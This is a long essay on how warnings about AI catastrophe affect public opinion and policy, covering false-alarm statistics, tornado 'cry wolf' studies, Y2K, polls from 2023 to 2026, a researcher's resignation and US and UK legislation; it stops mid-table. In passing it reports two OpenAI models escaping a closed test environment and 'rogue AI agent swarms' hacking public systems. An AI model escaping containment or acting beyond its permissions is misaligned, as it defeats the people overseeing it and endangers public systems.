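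In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. After reading it, the 97 people in this group had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

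Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the fear that humans will lose control of AI, although that is the fear an article about doomsday might seem most likely to increase.

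The result on safety testing is uncertain because the questions before and after the reading were different. If the later questions were harder to agree with, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times. If the packet did reduce confidence in testing, it weakened people's belief in one of the main remedies, and the theory of fear appeals implies that this would make them less likely to act.

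### Why most alarms can be false

People who hear many warnings must also decide how much to trust the next one. When a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that 1% of situations are dangerous, and that a system catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 situations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangers and raise 495 false alarms in the 9,900 safe situations. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be true.

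The table shows how the numbers change with the system and the danger, for 10,000 situations in each case.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| The system wrongly flags only 1% of safe situations | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| It flags only 1%, but catches only 60% of dangers | 60 | 99 | 38% | 40 |
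| The danger is ten times rarer | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 1 |

Better evidence can reduce false alarms without increasing the number of missed dangers, as in the second row. Demanding more certainty before giving a warning, without better evidence, usually leads to something like the third row, where alarms are more believable but four times as many dangers go unannounced.

Even in the original example, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to 15%, while silence lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether 15% is high enough to act on depends on the precaution. It would justify a precaution with a threshold of 10%, and a minor precaution with a threshold of 0.1% would be worth taking even at the 2% in the last row. An alarm with a bad record can therefore still be useful, although it won't justify some of the more burdensome responses.

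Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for warnings about AI. These warnings come from many people with different standards, and there is no agreed list of past alarms from which to calculate an error rate.

### Whether people stop listening

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when one appears. The best real-world evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

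In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After accounting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Casualties are a better measure than people's guesses about how they would behave, but areas with many false alarms could still differ in ways the analysis missed.

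Survey results are more mixed. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But the actual rate of false alarms did not predict what people thought the rate was. People may react to false alarms without keeping count of them, or something else about those counties may explain the difference.

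*Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate of false tornado alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common even reported being more likely to take shelter. The study relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and those who take tornadoes seriously may also notice more false alarms.

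False alarms probably do some damage, but people do not stop responding after a few of them. Tornado warnings have advantages that AI warnings lack: a single official agency issues them, the danger passes within an hour or so, and everyone in the area knows that tornadoes are real. With AI, one activist's failed prediction may harm the credibility of a scientist who never agreed with it.

Warnings can work better when they include a probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice, which was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing led them to follow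 it more often and make better decisions. In an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), probabilities also made people less reluctant to act when forecasts became less accurate.

This makes sense, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of ice has told people that the roads will probably be clear, while one who says only that the roads will freeze looks plainly wrong if they don't. Probabilities of AI catastrophe come from judgement rather than weather records covering thousands of nights, so they may not improve decisions as much. But they would show how sure the speaker is, as would a published scale like the one astronomers use for asteroids.

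### Disasters that people prevent

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. In the 1990s programmers warned that this problem, known as Y2K, might make software fail at the turn of the century, and some commentators predicted the collapse of banks, power grids and air travel. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checking and repairs. When 1 January 2000 brought only scattered problems, many people decided that Y2K had been a hoax.

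The quiet start to 2000 could not show whether the danger had been real, because little would have gone wrong either if the repairs had worked or if there had never been much danger. Better evidence comes from the faults that programmers found during testing and from the systems that nobody repaired properly. One such failure, in Sheffield, was serious but far short of the end of civilisation. A hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome.

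The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), made a good case that much of the spending on Y2K preparations was unnecessary. Countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also had few serious problems. This may be partly because they relied less on old software, or benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for customers elsewhere. The fault was real and some repairs were essential, but the most alarming predictions were wrong and some of the money was wasted.

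The same difficulty will arise with AI. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon, some people will credit the safeguards that developers added in 2025, and others will say that there was never any danger. Even if the safeguards prevented an attack, people may cite the lack of one as a reason to oppose further precautions. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by testing the same models without safeguards and recording the dangerous requests that the safeguards block.

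### AI forecasts that missed or moved

AI researchers have long been overconfident about when advances will come. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still need radiologists. These forecasts were about AI's abilities rather than catastrophe, but they are a fair reason to doubt precise dates from eminent people.

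Failed forecasts of catastrophe are harder to find, partly because few warnings include a date. Ben Garfinkel describes one about nanotechnology in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). When Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. This failed forecast is some evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, but not much about that of people who reached their views on AI independently.

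Other supposed false alarms were not predictions of catastrophe. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of a language model called GPT-2, mainly because of worries about spam and fake news. People now often retell this as a claim that the model was too dangerous for the world. The 2023 pause letter asked for a precaution but did not predict a disaster by any date. People can ask for a precaution without predicting a disaster, just as they can buy fire insurance without predicting a fire.

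Still, campaigners can earn a reputation for crying wolf without making a false prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict requirements for a class of models starting at 10^23 computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. When such models turn out to be fairly harmless, the public will reasonably question the judgement of people who wanted to treat them as dangerous.

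"AI 2027" shows how a date can overshadow the rest of a forecast. Many readers will remember only the year in the title, though its authors' median estimates were later than 2027 from the start. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Forecasters should change their estimates in response to evidence, as he did.

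Forecasts can also underestimate AI progress, as they did with the International Mathematical Olympiad. People are less likely to remember these errors as false reassurance, because nobody had issued a warning.

A forecast that gives a probability is not proved wrong just because the event does not happen. Shlegeris put the chance of major disruption from AI within a year at about 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of a year without it. A sceptic who puts the chance of disruption at 1% leaves a 99% chance. An uneventful year would therefore favour the sceptic, but only by 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If both repeated their forecasts every year, ten uneventful years would favour the sceptic by more than 8 to 1. Someone who repeats the same warning through an uneventful decade should therefore expect to lose credibility, though a single uneventful year should change few minds.

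### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and hit its glass doors with a chair. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, published about a week later, reports that the authorities had charged him with throwing an incendiary device. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was worried about existential threats. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man charged with murdering the head of a health insurer.

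Two days after the first attack, someone may have fired a gun near Altman's home. When Gizmodo published its article, the police had released the initial suspects and were still investigating, so nobody had established a connection with AI.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed the tone of the debate, saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. He contrasted people who expect AI to bring abundance with "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity.

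Gizmodo replied that AI executives had issued many of the same warnings. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". This is a good answer to anyone who blames only activists, but it does not show that the warnings were harmless, since a frightening statement could contribute to violence whoever made it.

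If the police account is accurate, fear of AI was probably part of the motive. It would still be unclear which statements the man had read, what else was going on in his life, and whether calmer language would have made a difference. Experiments cannot easily test whether alarming messages lead to violence. If a message reached 100 million people and moved one in 20 million to violence, it would lead to five attacks, but a study with a few thousand participants would almost certainly detect no effect. So neither the rarity of violence nor a single attack proves whether rhetoric has an effect.

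The charge is also too broad if it covers everyone who gives a high estimate of the risk. The remark about "Luigi'ing" executives calls for attacks on the people responsible for the danger, which is different from describing a danger, even a terrible one. If a warning did contribute to the attack, that would be a reason to word warnings more carefully, but it would not make the risk from AI any smaller.

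## How public concern has grown and how much it counts

To judge whether voters care about AI risk, a politician needs to know both whether they agree that AI is dangerous and how salient the issue is, meaning how prominent it is in their minds when they rank problems or vote. In the United States, agreement is now widespread, but salience is still low.

### Concern since 2023

Pollsters often change their questions, and only answers to the same question can show a trend. Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The share fell to 43% by November and to 36% by the end of 2024, the latter figure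 reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

Public concern did not rise steadily after the warnings of 2023. Americans were becoming more comfortable with AI in general at the time. Gallup (2026), in its surveys with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

Concern about extinction has since grown, mostly on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026. Both 2026 figures are above the 36% for all adults at the end of 2024, so concern among conservatives may have fallen and then risen again.

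Critch and Krueger feared that AI risk would divide the parties as climate change has, and there are signs of this. In another September survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But more than four in ten conservatives worry about extinction, so the split is far from complete.

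British opinion has moved in the same direction. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In the first year, 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) records a ten-point rise after the warnings of 2023. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 people in the UK were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity, though 43% expected to use it in the future.

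### How the question changes the answer

Two American polls in 2026 could give opposite impressions of public concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument a few months earlier, only 27% thought extinction was likely, Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The table shows both results alongside some of YouGov's.

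| Pollster | Date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
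| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls that found 46% and 73% asked different questions, so the 27-point difference doesn't measure how much concern rose in three years. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with than the claim that it will end the human race. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned because the harm would be so great, and still tell another pollster that extinction is unlikely.

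The word "likely" has no fixed meaning in these surveys. In April 2023, YouGov found that 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Few respondents can have meant that each of these was more than 50% likely, so the 44% for AI should not be read as a forecast.

The wording of a poll question sometimes makes little difference to the result. When YouGov asked in 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 58% supported it. Support was 61% among people who first read an argument in favour and 60% among those who read arguments on both sides.

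In mid-September 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. A Common Dreams headline read *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The three reports appeared within three days of each other and may describe the same poll, so they should not be counted as separate findings.

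When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 52% may fear both, since they had to pick one. But campaigners who talk only about loss of control leave out the danger that more people chose.

There is more agreement about what to do. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

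### Why concern carries little weight in elections

Voters can easily tell a pollster that AI worries them, but few rank it above issues such as the price of food. In The Argument's survey, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Since 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without making AI a priority, only about 2% held the belief and made AI a priority, which is around 7% of the believers. Among everyone else, the share was about 4 in 73, or 5%. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a political priority.

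Open-ended survey questions give a similar result. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which registered voters named the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, while government ethics had 9% and immigration 7%. AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

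AI looks more important when voters can choose as many issues as they like. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (Ardent, 2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC survey, a month after Coxon's post, 35% said AI was among the most important issues for their vote. But 85% said the same of the economy, 69% of health care and 64% of the war in Iran.

In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% named AI or data centres, compared with 93% who named inflation and the cost of living.

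Voters can have clear and sincere concerns about AI even when its salience is low. Voting on an issue is useful only if the candidates differ on it, and in July 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, by far the largest such share among the 12 policy areas that Daniller and colleagues asked about. Jain suggests that people may also give little weight to a danger that has not affected them. He compares AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that ending it was unpopular, but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The salience of AI could rise just as quickly after an AI disaster.

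Data centres have already made AI a local issue. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. *See CBS News exit poll results for the 2026 midterm elections* (De Pinto and Backus, 2026) reports that in Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed local data centres backed the winner, Sherrod Brown. They might have preferred him anyway, and people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without fearing that AI will cause extinction.

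### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards an AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

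Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days and had 169 million by 13 September. More senior people had said much the same to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team warned that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about a million views in 48 hours.

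Colleagues supported Coxon almost at once. Just after midnight in California on the night of the resignation, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan that involved continuing to build AI.

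This support is strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, because those people were confirming what they themselves believe. It is weaker evidence that they are right about AI, because colleagues read the same research and influence one another.

Some critics attacked Coxon himself, including David Sacks, who questioned his motives for resigning, and Hamiel, who mocked him. Money is an unlikely motive, since he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He might have wanted attention, or had help with his timing. If colleagues planned the announcement with him, their support would be weaker independent confirmation. But as Price advises, an attack on character matters only if it affects whether the warning is credible,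 and Hubinger's estimate of the risk does not depend on why Coxon resigned.

### Availability cascades

The post may have spread widely because it started an availability cascade, a process that Kuran and Sunstein describe. People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. When someone voices a fear in public, others can recall it more easily and find it more plausible, so some of them repeat it, which makes it more familiar still. People's concern for their reputation can add to the effect, because once a view seems popular, they may express it to fit in or keep quiet about their doubts.

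A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. People announce their conclusions in turn. If the first two both say the danger is real, a third person whose own clue suggests otherwise should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree based on only two clues. If there is no danger, the first two will both be wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3).

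In the model, people see only each other's conclusions. A cascade is easier to break when people can also see the reasons, or when someone with much better evidence speaks up. Hubinger and Benton knew Anthropic from the inside, so they were not simply copying the crowd, but most of the people who shared the thread didn't have that knowledge.

Small differences in how readily people share a message can also have very large effects on how far it spreads. Suppose each round of sharing reaches 1.2 times as many people as the last for one post, and 1.5 times as many for another. If both start with the same number of people, the second post reaches about 87 times as many new people as the first by the twentieth round of growth. Coxon's thread may therefore have spread further than Sharma's only because it was slightly easier to share, or because an influential account picked it up early, neither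 of which would make his argument any better.

### Other explanations for the spread

Lichtenberg emphasises timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. In February and March 2026 American opinion turned against them, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good. People who already resented the industry were probably more willing to believe the worst about it. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got little attention, so resentment of data centres can only be part of the explanation.

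Coxon's warning may also have been more believable because of the incidents of summer 2026 and the employees' letter that July, which asked for tools to pace AI development. The letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and it followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. After that, readers could hardly dismiss Coxon as one eccentric employee. His resignation gave people a simpler story to share than the letter's request for policy tools.

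Hubinger's reply came early enough to help the thread spread, and later endorsements gave journalists a reason to keep covering it. Politicians from both parties responded within about two days, but the thread was already famous by then, so their reactions were partly a result of its reach.

The message may also have mattered. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people were especially willing to share information after reading a doom message about climate change, and Coxon's warning was blunter than Leike's complaint about "shiny products", though Sharma's was blunt too. These explanations could all be true, and a cascade could have occurred as well, but because everything happened at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

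### What 169 million views can show

View counts on X can overstate how many people read a post, because X can count the same person more than once and someone who scrolls past a post may not read it. If the thread appeared on each user's screen three times on average, 169 million views would mean about 56 million users. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) nevertheless describes the posts as "seen by 100 million people", and Lichtenberg writes of 100 million accounts as if they had endorsed the message, though some of those users must have been laughing at it.

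The count shows that a warning of extinction can now reach a mass audience, which should make the subject less embarrassing for researchers to raise. Similar warnings from Leike and Sharma reached far fewer people, but the difference in audience is not evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right.

It also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. YouGov's figures for liberals compare 2023 with 2026, so they cannot separate the effect of one week in September from that of the three years before it. Quinnipiac's polls are closer together, but they asked a different question. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the employees' letter and Coxon's thread. People can become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life, but these polls show no general turn against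 AI in the weeks after the thread.

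## How warnings have moved government policy

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, yet since 2023 governments have held summits, founded institutes and passed laws about its worst risks. Two older political theories help explain how an issue can reach officials without first becoming a priority for voters.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that governments usually act when three "streams" meet. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.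 When all three favour action, a window opens, and people with a proposal ready try to get it through before the window closes.

This helps to explain why policy can stay the same for years and then change within weeks. If each stream favoured action one year in four, independently of the others, all three would favour it at once in only one year in 64. In practice the streams influence one another, because a disaster can change the public mood and prompt officials to look for proposals.

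In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores until some event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People then discover what a solution would cost, lose interest and move on to another issue. But the agencies and programmes that governments created while enthusiasm was high often continue after interest fades.

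Almost any decision can be described in hindsight as three streams meeting, so these theories are better at ordering events than at explaining them. To find out what the warnings contributed, we have to ask whether incidents, elections, lobbying or rivalry with China would have led to the same decisions anyway.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Six days later all three signed the statement on extinction, and on 7 June Sunak's government announced a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the warnings influenced this decision, though the government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on a technology after leaving the European Union, and AI safety suited him because no other country had taken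 the lead on it.

In a speech in October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took the possibility of extinction seriously but told people not to lose sleep over it, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration was easy to sign because it committed them to little beyond further talks and research.

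The safety institutes were a more lasting result. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. Their main job was to test advanced models, and neither required a new law. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the Bletchley summit, went further than the declaration. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. The Associated Press reported that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that Biden was already concerned. The subject's link with science fiction has put off some researchers,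 but it may have increased Biden's interest.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that did not comply.

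OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses of the legislature passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller models, took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Earlier that month, however, he had distinguished "demonstrable" risks from "hypothetical" ones and worried about a chilling effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

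Newsom's later signing of SB 53 suggests that he objected more to the burden on companies than to the vetoed bill's focus on the largest models. He signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It too applies only to the most heavily trained models, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The main difference is that it places a lighter burden on companies. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits or a shutdown capability. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

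The cost to industry explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047 better than any judgement about the risk does. Warnings had led the legislature to consider the subject, but companies had much more influence over what the governor would sign. The bill still influenced later law, because after the veto Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended much of what the later bill, SB 53, contains.

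New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### From safety to security

National governments were moving in the opposite direction. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. A week later, its success caused US technology shares to fall sharply.

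Vice President JD Vance told the next AI summit, in Paris on 11 February, that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He was dismissive and somewhat mocking, but he also argued that when a large company asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it.

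In an interview with the *New York Times* that May, Vance said he had read "AI 2027". Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He did not treat the warning as absurd, but he saw rivalry with China as the obstacle to pausing, and a more persuasive account of the danger would not have removed it.

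Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the work continued under the new names, which suggests that these changes were not the end of Downs's cycle, in which interest fades. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described tests in which the two institutes had found weaknesses in the companies' systems. Calling the work "security" may have protected it, since a government that dismisses "safety" still wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

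The Senate also departed from the White House's position on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Fear of extinction can explain only a little of that margin, because many senators wanted to protect children, musicians and their states' powers.

### Trump, Sacks and the "hoax"

The first serious challenge to the administration's approach came in May 2026 from Anthropic's highly capable Mythos model. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that the model worried the White House enough for it to consider a 90-day review of frontier models before release. David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief and still co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, joined industry leaders in objecting that three months was a very long time in AI and that China could race ahead in the meantime.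 Trump then weakened the plan.

Officials were considering stricter oversight four months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, well before the warnings went viral. They also disagreed with one another. On 2 September, six days before Coxon's posts, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that wanted other countries to follow its AI policy while it was still arguing about that policy at home.

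Trump's answer to the September warnings was the most prominent use of ridicule so far. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that on 14 September Trump called them part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an on-stage interview with Huang, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

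Trump gave reasons as well as insults. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to a post in which he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China would do nothing to hold AI back, and that AI and data centres would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet. If those two claims are true, there is more to lose by slowing down, but a catastrophe is no less likely, so they don't show that the warnings are a hoax. His question about industry leaders is fair, but one possible answer is that the leaders mean what they say.

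Sacks used milder language in an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." Elsewhere he blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts on the podcast "All-In" suggested the reaction to Coxon was a coordinated operation linked to the coming election and competition from open-source AI.

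In private, administration officials were split over whether to rein AI in, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, adds that they were debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. Both accounts are second-hand. If the second is right, some officials who wanted more control may have been thinking of a financial crash rather than extinction.

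By late September, Trump's position was unusual among world leaders. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. The contrast weakened the argument that America could not risk being cautious because China was not.

### Congress finds proposals

On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Basu wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year. Lawmakers did propose AI bills, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 that had passed House committees without reaching a vote of the full chamber. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

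Coxon's posts and the statements of other AI company employees drew new attention to such proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier to set up a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu promoted a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that would let a person turn a system off. The Republican senator John Kennedy also planned a kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). No vote was scheduled on any of the Senate proposals.

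In a letter that Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any lingering doubt about what agents could do. Insiders' warnings probably explain why they wrote that week, but the incidents gave them evidence that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the odds of extinction. The House then left for a six-week recess that ran until after the midterm elections. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should not "smother American innovation".

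Later proposals were much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the Senate was debating a ban on such laws 17 months earlier.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
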